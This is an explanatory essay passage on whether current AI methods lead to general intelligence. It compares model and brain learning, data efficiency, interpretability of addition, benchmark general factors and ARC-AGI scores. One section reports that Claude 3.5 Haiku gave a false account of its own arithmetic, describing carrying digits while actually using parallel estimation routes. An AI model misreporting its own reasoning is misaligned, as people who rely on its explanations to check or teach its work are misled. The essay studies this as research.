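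The theorem implies that a general learner needs assumptions that suit its world. Legg and Hutter give the example of the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Both answers fit the data, so only a preference for simple rules can exclude 58. People get some of their assumptions from evolution, while a neural network's come from its design and training. The theorem favours neither source, but it suggests looking for a model's weaknesses where its assumptions fit the problem badly.

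Legg and Hutter allow that a stronger theorem might one day limit how well any computable agent can perform, though they knew of none. If people performed above that limit, it would prove that human thought involves something no computer can do. That would be a much better reason than any now available to insist that a general intelligence must work the way a brain does.

### Bodies and evolution

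Some researchers think current models fall short of general intelligence because they have no body to keep alive. *Narrow and general intelligence* (Markose, Prescott and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dozen papers on the subject. It reports that many of the collection's editors trace the breadth of human intelligence to the need to keep the body's internal conditions stable in changing and often hostile surroundings. An animal that has to find water, stay warm and avoid predators cannot specialise in one problem. It also sets its own goals, whereas people usually assign a model its tasks.

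The experiments in the collection are small. One team built a simulated animal that balanced its needs for heat and water in three situations. Another team used an evolutionary process to produce networks that learned to find food, imitate simple logic circuits and balance a pole on a cart. Markose and colleagues themselves question how a system that learns preassigned tasks could reach AGI, which in their view usually includes choosing one's own goals. So far, giving a system simulated needs or a simulated body has not produced general intelligence either.

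The embodiment argument is a plausible account of why animals developed flexible minds, but a less convincing account of what machines require. Animals must deal with many kinds of problem to survive. Training a machine on many kinds of problem might have a similar effect, though only experiments can show how similar. The argument is strongest for tasks that depend on physical experience, such as judging whether a stack of boxes will fall, and for work in which nobody supplies the goal.

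Human evolution proves that at least one route to general intelligence exists, but it is weak evidence of how many others there are. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved flight separately, with quite different wings, which was good evidence even before the first aeroplane that flight did not depend on one particular design. Human-level intelligence, as far as anyone knows, evolved only once. That could be because there is only one route, or because there are hundreds and evolution happened to take one of them.

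### Which differences count

Brains are the only systems known to have general intelligence, and current AI methods do not work the way brains do, so sceptics are entitled to ask for other evidence that these methods can become general. But the lack of a precedent is not evidence that a method will fail, so differing from the brain does not by itself rule out general intelligence.

A system cannot be generally intelligent if its mechanism works only on the cases its builders prepared for. Deep Blue was narrow because its rules for scoring positions applied only to chess, and it would have been just as narrow if those rules had run on living neurons. A machine that adds by carrying digits is no more like a brain than a table of sums is, but unlike the table, it can add numbers that nobody gave it in advance.

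Neural networks are harder to judge because nobody writes their rules by hand. Training can leave the same network with a memorised answer to one question and a procedure that works for a whole class of others. To use the first premise against current models, a sceptic therefore has to show that they fail on tasks outside their training where people would cope, not just that they differ from brains.

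## How differently do current models and brains solve the same tasks?

People and language models can both add 36 and 59, or guess the next word of a sentence. The sceptic's first premise is that they do so in different ways, which could mean that they learned differently, needed different amounts of experience, or take different steps when they answer. The differences in learning are large and well documented. Researchers know less about the steps, mainly because nobody can yet trace a sum through a human brain as they can through a model.

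### How each one learns

Backpropagation calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, and gradient descent then uses this to adjust the connections. A network with only two connections in a row can illustrate the procedure.

1. The network receives the number 2. The first connection multiplies it by 0.5, giving 1, and the second multiplies that by 3, so the output is 3.
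2. The right answer was 5. A common measure of error is half the squared difference, E = ½(3 − 5)² = 2.
3. Working backwards, the chain rule of calculus gives the slope of E for each connection, meaning how fast E changes as the connection gets stronger. For the second connection, the slope is the difference at the output times the number that came in, −2 × 1 = −2. For the first it is −2 × 3 × 2 = −12, where the 3 is the strength of the second connection.
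4. Each connection moves a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.01, the second goes from 3 to 3.02 and the first from 0.5 to 0.62. The same input now produces about 3.74, which is closer to 5.

A large language model goes through the same steps with billions of connections. In pretraining, the lower the probability it gave to the actual next word, the larger its error.

Brains learn at least partly by strengthening and weakening synapses, the junctions between neurons. Step 3 would be difficult for them because the correction to the first connection depends on the strength of the second. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports that changes at a synapse in the cortex seem to depend only on the activity of the two neurons it joins, perhaps together with a chemical signal that reaches many cells at once. Backpropagation also needs a separate backward phase, stored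 values from the forward phase, and a return pathway whose connections exactly match the forward ones. Francis Crick raised objections of this sort in 1989.

In *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020), Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed a way round these objections. The cortex has many feedback connections, which may push neurons towards the activity they should have had rather than carry error signals directly. The difference between a neuron's activity with and without this push would then be a usable error signal, available at the synapse. Yuan (2020), in *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*, quotes the team's argument that evolution would favour "getting as close as possible to computing the gradients" that efficient learning needs. This was a hypothesis about what brains ought to do, with little direct evidence at the time.

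Some evidence has since come from mice. Backpropagation gives every unit in a network its own correction, and neuroscientists doubted that living circuits were precise enough to do the same, according to MIT. The idea was also hard to test because nobody knows how a particular neuron contributes to most behaviour. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by setting the neurons' contributions themselves. They picked two intermingled groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and rewarded the mouse according to each group's activity. They then looked for teaching signals in the dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive input.

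The signals were positive or negative depending on each neuron's role in the task, and they predicted how activity would change as the mouse learned. In the version published in Nature, Francioni and colleagues also report that disrupting the signals with light impaired learning. This is good evidence that the cortex can tailor corrections to single neurons. It is much weaker evidence for backpropagation, because other learning rules also use tailored corrections and because the task depended directly on ten neurons at most.

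Computer models show that a rule of this kind could work. The simulated network in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* computes its errors inside dendrites, as the difference between excitation from higher layers and inhibition from neighbouring cells, and still learns across several layers. But *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of such rules, finds none that matches backpropagation in both scale and range of use. Brains may therefore approximate the corrections that backpropagation computes, but nobody has shown that they do, and they almost certainly don't compute them the same way.

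Artificial and biological neurons are not very alike either. In a 2026 study of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, researchers found that dendrites can act independently of the rest of their cell. One biological neuron may therefore work like a small network. But theoretical models often treat a neuron as a single uniform unit, as Mesa (2026) points out in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*.

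### How much language each one needs

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three, according to Frank (2026) in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites a figure of about 350 million words for the average college-age person. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a mid-sized model trained on 5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about 1.3 tokens per word, that is nearly 4 trillion words, or 11,000 times the college-age person's total.

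The comparison is rough because a child who hears "cup" usually also sees a cup and may be holding it, while most of a model's training data is text alone. But a more careful comparison is unlikely to eliminate an 11,000-fold difference.

Researchers are also testing how much of this text a model needs. Since 2023, they have entered small language models in the BabyLM Challenge, which limits training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. A common test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) collects the best results. These can be compared with the scores in *Reading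 Without a Reader* (2026) for Pythia, a family of models trained in the usual way on far more text.

| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, a BabyLM winner | 10 million | 0.81 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | about 230 billion | 0.74 |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | about 230 billion | 0.81 |
| Individual people | – | about 0.9 |

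GPT-BERT, trained on 10 million words, matched a model trained on more than 20,000 times as many. Most of the gap in data is therefore not inherent to neural networks, at least for basic grammar. The result somewhat overstates GPT-BERT's data efficiency, because the model went through its text several times and was partly trained to fill in missing words using the words on both sides. A third of its text also came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model.

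Small models do worse on rarer grammar. Bazin and colleagues report that a model trained on 10 million words scored only 0.65 on constructions that linguists consider especially hard to learn from examples, and did barely better than chance at forming questions. Children reach adult-like grammar by about five, after hearing some 50 million words. Training models on speech to children rather than Wikipedia made no consistent difference. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn in computationally distinct ways. This seems right, although a test that compares pairs of written sentences might miss some of what speech to children teaches.

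Limiting training data hurts models' knowledge of the world more than their grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a grammar test, but that scores on a test of everyday knowledge stayed close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on transcripts of what individual children aged 6 to 36 months heard, similarly found acceptable progress on grammar but less on meaning and world knowledge.

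The organisers of the challenge had hoped to save computing power by replacing some tests that require extra training with tests that need only a prompt. They dropped the idea because models trained on so little text do not reliably learn from a prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work that found the internal machinery for this ability develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning is a large part of what makes a model general-purpose, so the extra text seems to supply something more important than vocabulary, though a child learns new tasks without that much text.

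Frank's study suggests one reason why children need so little. It used parents' reports on 1,841 children, aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The study models a child's ability to say words as

θ(t) = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H

where t is the child's age, a₀ is a reference age, ξ is the child's basic efficiency as a learner and H is the number of waking hours in which words can accumulate. The probability that a child says a particular word depends on θ minus the word's difficulty. The important quantity is κ. If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts equally, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds that the child says the word. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at the lower figure, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

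Small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had κ values around 1. Frank suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing improve and they use words they already know to work out new ones. The study is based on statistical fits and parents' reports, so it cannot show which explanation is right. It also leaves open whether a much larger model, which can learn from context, would speed up too.

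### Evolution and energy

Evolution gave children a head start, but it cannot have worked much like pretraining. Defenders of current methods often reply that evolution "trained" the brain for hundreds of millions of years, so a fair count should include that experience. But the human genome contains no English vocabulary, and its roughly 3 billion letters would fit in less than a gigabyte, too little to specify each of the brain's trillions of synapses. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, explains that the genome encodes the processes by which cells develop and respond, not a blueprint for the organism.

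Evolution could pass on a good way of learning, with assumptions that suit the world children are born into. The closest counterpart to evolution in AI is researchers' work designing networks and training methods. That work also takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that companies use many times as much on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs.

A more convincing form of the objection treats pretraining as the equivalent of evolution and childhood together. The fair comparison is then between an adult learning something new and a trained model learning from examples in its prompt. Both can often learn from a handful of examples. This removes much of the gap for tasks that resemble the training data, but it does not explain why children can develop the same ability from so few words.

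Energy use differs even more. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, though the estimate is uncertain because it relies on the company's vague public statements. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. The training run therefore used as much energy as nearly 90,000 brains use from birth to age twenty.

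However, a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Google estimates that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds. An agent that works on a problem for hours needs far more. Energy use affects what a machine's work costs, and so which tasks are commercially viable, but a high cost would not make the machine's intelligence less general.

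### How models add

Knowing how a model was trained isn't enough to tell us how it adds two numbers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* explains how they trained a "replacement model" to imitate parts of the original using components that are easier to interpret. These components, called features, tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then mapped which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

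The model used two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, because the model had memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

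When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The trace showed that it had used the two parallel routes instead. According to Anthropic, the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately, and it learned the explanations from text in which people describe their own working. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about the method, whether or not it sounds human.

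The model used the memorised step well beyond plain arithmetic, so the step is more flexible than a table of sums, which is useless for any case its builders left out. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the volume's year, the model had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, to get 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the model was using the feature to add.

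A smaller network shows even more clearly that training can produce a procedure nobody wrote. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a twelve-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but after much more training it could also add the pairs left out of its training.

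It did so with trigonometry. For a dial with p positions, the network represents each number a as an angle, θₐ = 2πka/p, where k is a whole number that sets how far round the dial each step goes. It stores the angle as a sine and a cosine, then combines two numbers in the way these identities describe:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

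In effect, the network turns the dial by one angle and then by the other. It then scores every possible answer c by cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. On the twelve-hour clock with k = 1, the number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. The wrong answers 1 and 3 are each 30° away and score 0.87.

Nanda's dial had 113 positions, so the nearest wrong answers would score more than 0.99 and be hard to rule out. The network added up the scores from several dials with different values of k, which made wrong answers easier to rule out because one that scored well on one dial scored badly on another.

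*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three large language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape that goes round like a dial while also climbing, and add them using a version of the same method. The researchers confirmed this by changing the helices inside the models and seeing the answers change. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* found that some layers approximate the size of the answer while others compute exact properties, such as whether it is odd or even, which resembles Claude's two routes.

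Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, also uses its method for arithmetic to answer calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts that into February, according to Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Few people would do it that way, but the model is reusing a general procedure on a new kind of problem, which one would hope to see in a general system and would not expect from a collection of separate tricks.

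It is hard to say how much this differs from what a brain does, because researchers have no neuron-by-neuron trace of human addition to compare with the model's. Many people also memorise single-digit sums and estimate the size of an answer, and adults who add quickly do not always carry digits in their heads.

### Similar patterns in models and brains

Researchers can compare models and brains less directly by testing whether a model's internal activity predicts a brain's. They record brain activity in people who are reading or listening, give the same text to a language model, and save the numbers from one of its layers. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the brain activity from those numbers, and test it on sentences they didn't use to fit it.

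In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022), Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King compared language models with recordings of 102 people's brain responses to 400 sentences. They found that the match between model and brain depended mainly on how well the model predicted words from their context. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models and reported that, on some datasets, the best models predicted nearly all the variation in brain responses that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings.

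Later work gives reasons for caution about such high scores. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) re-examined some widely used recordings and found that some earlier studies had split moments only seconds apart between the fitting data and the testing data. Because brain activity changes slowly, a trivial predictor that used only which moments were close in time did better than the language models. Even a sound result shows only that the model contains information also present in the brain, in a form that a simple formula can extract, and two systems can hold the same information but use it differently.

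The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, is that models represent things more similarly as they become more capable, even if one learned from text and another from images. A representation here is the list of numbers a model uses to encode an item such as a picture or a sentence. Huh and colleagues suggest this happens because all the models are approximating the same underlying world. If brains also approximate that world, more capable models should match brains better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews brain-scanning studies to test that prediction.

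Huh and colleagues measured the similarity between two models by taking each item in a set, finding its ten nearest neighbours in each model, and calculating the share that the two lists had in common. The overlap between language models and vision models rose with the models' ability, but only to about 0.16 out of 1, so more than eight in ten neighbours were different. The agreement was still real, because chance alone would give 0.01 with roughly a thousand items.

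In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues challenged part of the evidence that models represent things more similarly as they grow. Larger models can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons, so the team shuffled the items to see what score each pair of models would get by chance, and corrected for it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the upward trend then largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but survived for measures based on neighbours. Larger models are more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

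That correction is now also disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the overall trend can vanish because of how the correction treats the best-matching layers, so models might be converging overall after all. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no agreement on what models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and considers a more modest reading in which models share a statistical picture of whatever produced their data.

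The modest reading is safer, but it makes the hypothesis weaker evidence about brains. Most models learn from text that people wrote and photographs that people took and captioned, so they could resemble each other and us because people had already organised the material. That resemblance would still count against the idea that models solve tasks in a wholly alien way.

### Which differences limit generality

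Many of these differences matter only to engineers or biologists. Whether a system's error signals travel through dendrites or a chip's memory doesn't affect the range of tasks it can perform. Proof that the cortex uses backpropagation wouldn't make any model more capable. Adding by turning dials doesn't limit the network either, since the method works for numbers it has never seen.

Claude's method of addition could fail if its estimate of the sum is off by more than five. The answer would then be wrong by ten or more, even though its last digit would be right. A person carrying digits would not usually make that mistake. The model can avoid it by writing out the steps, as people do on paper, so this limits its mental arithmetic but hardly its intelligence. Its false account of its own method is a more serious weakness, because some human work, such as teaching or finding the source of an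 error, depends on knowing how one reached an answer.

Current models need far more data than brains do, and this is the difference most likely to limit their generality. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had the equivalent of 200 years of practice, yet at first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew (Sublime, 2024, *The AI Race*). A person who has learned the game can play on a new map at once. Language models handle new cases much better than AlphaStar did because they are trained on a broad body of text and can use it through in-context learning. But nobody can supply trillions of words about a rare disease, a newly founded company or a prototype machine. A general intelligence would have to learn about such things from a few examples and, unless it can learn after deployment, keep relearning them from its prompt.

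## Does success at some tasks predict success at others?

Some employers give job applicants a short reasoning test because people who do well on it also do better at the job, on average. If a machine's success at some tasks similarly predicted success at others, that would be good evidence that current methods lead toward general intelligence.

### How much a success counts

H is the hypothesis that the method lies on a path to general intelligence. The likelihood ratio, the fraction at the end of Bayes' rule, is the chance of a success if H is true divided by the chance of the same success if H is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a person starts with 20 per cent confidence in H, or odds of 1 to 4.

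| Illustrative success | Chance if H is true | Chance if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product that sells | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% |
| A feat that narrow methods rarely manage | 0.6 | 0.06 | 10 | 71% |

The second success is stronger evidence for H. It is less likely than the first if H is true, but far less likely than the first if H is false. Failing an easy test can also be stronger evidence than passing it. The chance of failing to sell is 0.1 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false, so a failure would halve the odds of H and lower the person's probability for it to 11 per cent.

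Ten successes that are each weak evidence can add up, but only if they are independent. Ten likelihood ratios of 1.125 multiply to about 3.2, enough to raise a probability of 20 per cent to 45 per cent. But if all ten products sold because the same model writes fluent text, the last nine add almost nothing to the first. Weighing a list of successes therefore requires knowing how success at different tasks is correlated, and why.

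### Why one test predicts others in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as Classics, French and mathematics with their ability to tell musical notes apart. Children who did well at one tended to do well at the rest. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in nearly every varied set of mental tests. They summarise it with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores.

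In the simplest version, a person's score on test i, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

where g is the person's level on the general factor, λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on it, and eᵢ is everything particular to that test. The correlation between two tests is then λ₁ × λ₂. If both values are 0.7, the correlation is 0.49. Someone who beats 84 per cent of people on one test will, as a best guess, beat about 69 per cent on the other. That is a useful prediction, though far from a certain one.

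Psychologists still disagree about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman thought of the general factor as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern could arise without any single general ability. If each test draws on a random half of 100 independent mental processes, two tests will share about 25 of the 50 that each uses, which produces a correlation of about 0.5. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities help each other grow during childhood. For example, reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier.

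These explanations all depend on people having the same kind of brain and developing in roughly the same way. A chess program has none of the other processes that a human player uses, so its chess rating doesn't predict how well it would do at an unrelated task such as speaking French. Even in people, a test score predicts less about other abilities when someone has practised for the test. Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues found in 2007 that the gains from practice and coaching were mostly not gains in the general factor.

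Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence, because the link between solving such puzzles and wider ability holds, at best, "in one species". They are right that nobody can assume the link holds in machines, but researchers can look for it, as Spearman did in children.

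### Do models have a general factor?

Early studies mostly found that a single general factor explained much of the difference in language models' test scores. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, David Ilić (2023) analysed public test results for 1,232 models and found that one factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, about twice the usual figure for people. Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) studied 591 models and 12 tests, and again found that models good at one test tended to be good at the others. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) instead found that their 29 models differed along three dimensions, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

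Success at some tests predicted success at others for the models and tasks that Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected standard test scores for about 100 models and looked for the few dimensions that best summarised them. One dimension captured about 80 per cent of the variation, and three captured about 97 per cent. From these dimensions, they could predict how well stronger models, including GPT-4, would do as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools.

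Epoch AI has since turned the idea into a running index. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale of general capability. Epoch AI borrows the method from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. The model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50 per cent. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results together. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), starts from a deliberately simple assumption: accuracy rises roughly in line with capability, except on benchmarks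 that are far too easy or too hard.

Epoch AI's scores differ much less between subjects within a single model than between models. Epoch sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. The two subjects are 6 points apart, while Fable 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 44 points apart.

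The index assumes a single dimension rather than testing for one, so it supports a general factor less strongly than it appears to. The procedure will return the best single number for each model even if one number is a poor summary. When Epoch AI's Greg Burnham looked for further dimensions in 2025, he found one that he called "Claudiness". Models high on it, mostly Anthropic's Claude models, were good at agent work and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Researchers also usually build benchmarks from tasks that people find hard, and a set of tasks that people find trivial might rank the models differently.

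A general factor also reflects only how models rank against each other, while general intelligence requires an adequate level of performance on each test. If every model scores exactly 50 points lower on test B than on test A, the correlation between the tests is a perfect 1, yet a model that scores 90 on A scores only 40 on B.

In July 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared models' time horizons across domains. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The best models had horizons of between about 50 minutes and more than three hours in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tests of using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Horizons were growing at similar rates in both groups of tasks, so a ranking of models would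 have shown little of this gap.

Those figures are from several model generations ago, and the size of the gap may have changed a great deal. METR's newest results cover only AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that abilities in this area are also becoming harder to measure.

### Size and shared training

Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. AI models' scores on different tasks can correlate for a similar reason. Newer models usually have more training data and computing power, which improve most scores at once. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, their measures of ability rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

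Statisticians can estimate how much of a correlation a shared cause explains. Suppose, with invented figures, that two tests correlate at 0.85 with each other, and each correlates at 0.9 with training computation. The shared cause alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Among models with the same training computation, the remaining correlation is

(0.85 − 0.81) / √((1 − 0.81)(1 − 0.81)) = 0.04 / 0.19 ≈ 0.21

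Two tests whose scores are almost perfectly correlated across all models could be nearly unrelated among models of one generation, much as children's shoe size predicts reading ability across a whole school but barely does within one class.

Real data are less extreme. Ilić found a correlation of only 0.49 between a model's size and its general factor score, so size accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores. But size is a rough measure of training, since two models with the same number of connections can learn from very different amounts of text. Many of the 1,232 models were also modified copies of a few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,232 unrelated models would.

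Companies also train on much the same text and try to do well on the same well-known tests, so two scores can rise together because developers worked on both. Scores can still predict performance on the kinds of tasks developers cover, but they are unreliable for predicting performance on neglected tasks. Those tasks matter to the sceptic, who suspects that companies cover the tasks that make money.

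More data and computing power improve a language model at law, chemistry and programming together, whereas larger versions of Deep Blue would have improved only at chess. This broad improvement is a problem for the sceptic, because it is unlikely for a method confined to separate tricks. It doesn't show whether [practice at one task causes the gains at another](#) or the training data cover them all.

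### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras software for building neural networks, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring intelligence by skill at all. Developers can buy as much skill at a task as they like, either by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. The skill then reflects the developers' intelligence, or their budget. Chollet defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and ways of learning them, his formula amounts to

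intelligence ≈ skill × difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts, and experience is what it learns from after that. The difficulty of generalising is how far the final test differs from both. If two players with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000, their tournament results would be equal, but the first would score about a thousand times higher on this measure.

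A large budget makes success at a task likely whether or not the method is general, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1 and makes the success weaker evidence of generality. Restricting the budget raises the ratio again.

Defining general intelligence as efficient learning may demand too much. A machine that learned every human job slowly, from vast amounts of data, could still do them all, and it would need to learn efficiently only where data are scarce.

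### The ARC-AGI tests in order

Chollet designed a test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule and requires knowledge only of basic concepts such as objects, counting and symmetry. Solim LeGris and colleagues (2024) gave the puzzles to more than 1,700 people, who on average solved 76 per cent of the easier public set and 64 per cent of the harder one.

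GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations. Scores then rose slowly until December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. OpenAI had included some of the public puzzles in o3's training.

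In March 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2, which it says has the same format as the first test but resists brute force. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, and the average person solved about 60 per cent. The version of o3 that OpenAI sold to the public scored 53 per cent on the first test and about 3 per cent on the second. Although the two tests look very similar, success at the first predicted almost nothing about success at the second.

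Models then caught up within a year. ARC Prize (2025) reported that by December 2025 the best commercial model had reached 37.6 per cent, and a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers had reached 54 per cent. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent. The contest entries, which run offline on limited hardware, improved more slowly at first. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent, at 20 cents a puzzle. In December 2026 four teams passed 85 per cent, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25 per cent (Faisal, 2026, in *ARC Prize 2026*).

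ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the official score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a baseline from people seeing the game for the first time. A player gets 100 per cent only by completing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. People can finish all the games, but a person who took more actions than the baseline on any level would score less than 100 per cent.

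The best model scored 0.51 per cent on the puzzle games in March. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize examined 160 runs by two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which still scored below 1 per cent, and traced the scores to recurring errors. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent, although it had already proved a long-standing conjecture in mathematics. We would expect a person who had done that to cope with a simple puzzle game, because people who do well at some mental tasks tend to do well at others. That general factor in people was a very poor guide to how the model would score.

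Part of the explanation lay outside the model. The official testing software discarded the model's reasoning between moves, so OpenAI changed one setting to keep the reasoning and another to compress long histories instead of cutting them off. This tripled the score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but Sol finished all six levels with the new settings. Zeng and colleagues went further by having models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. This raised Sol's score on the published games from 13 to 95 per cent without changing the model.

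In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent with a version that preserves its reasoning, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track play.

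| Model, December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard software | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
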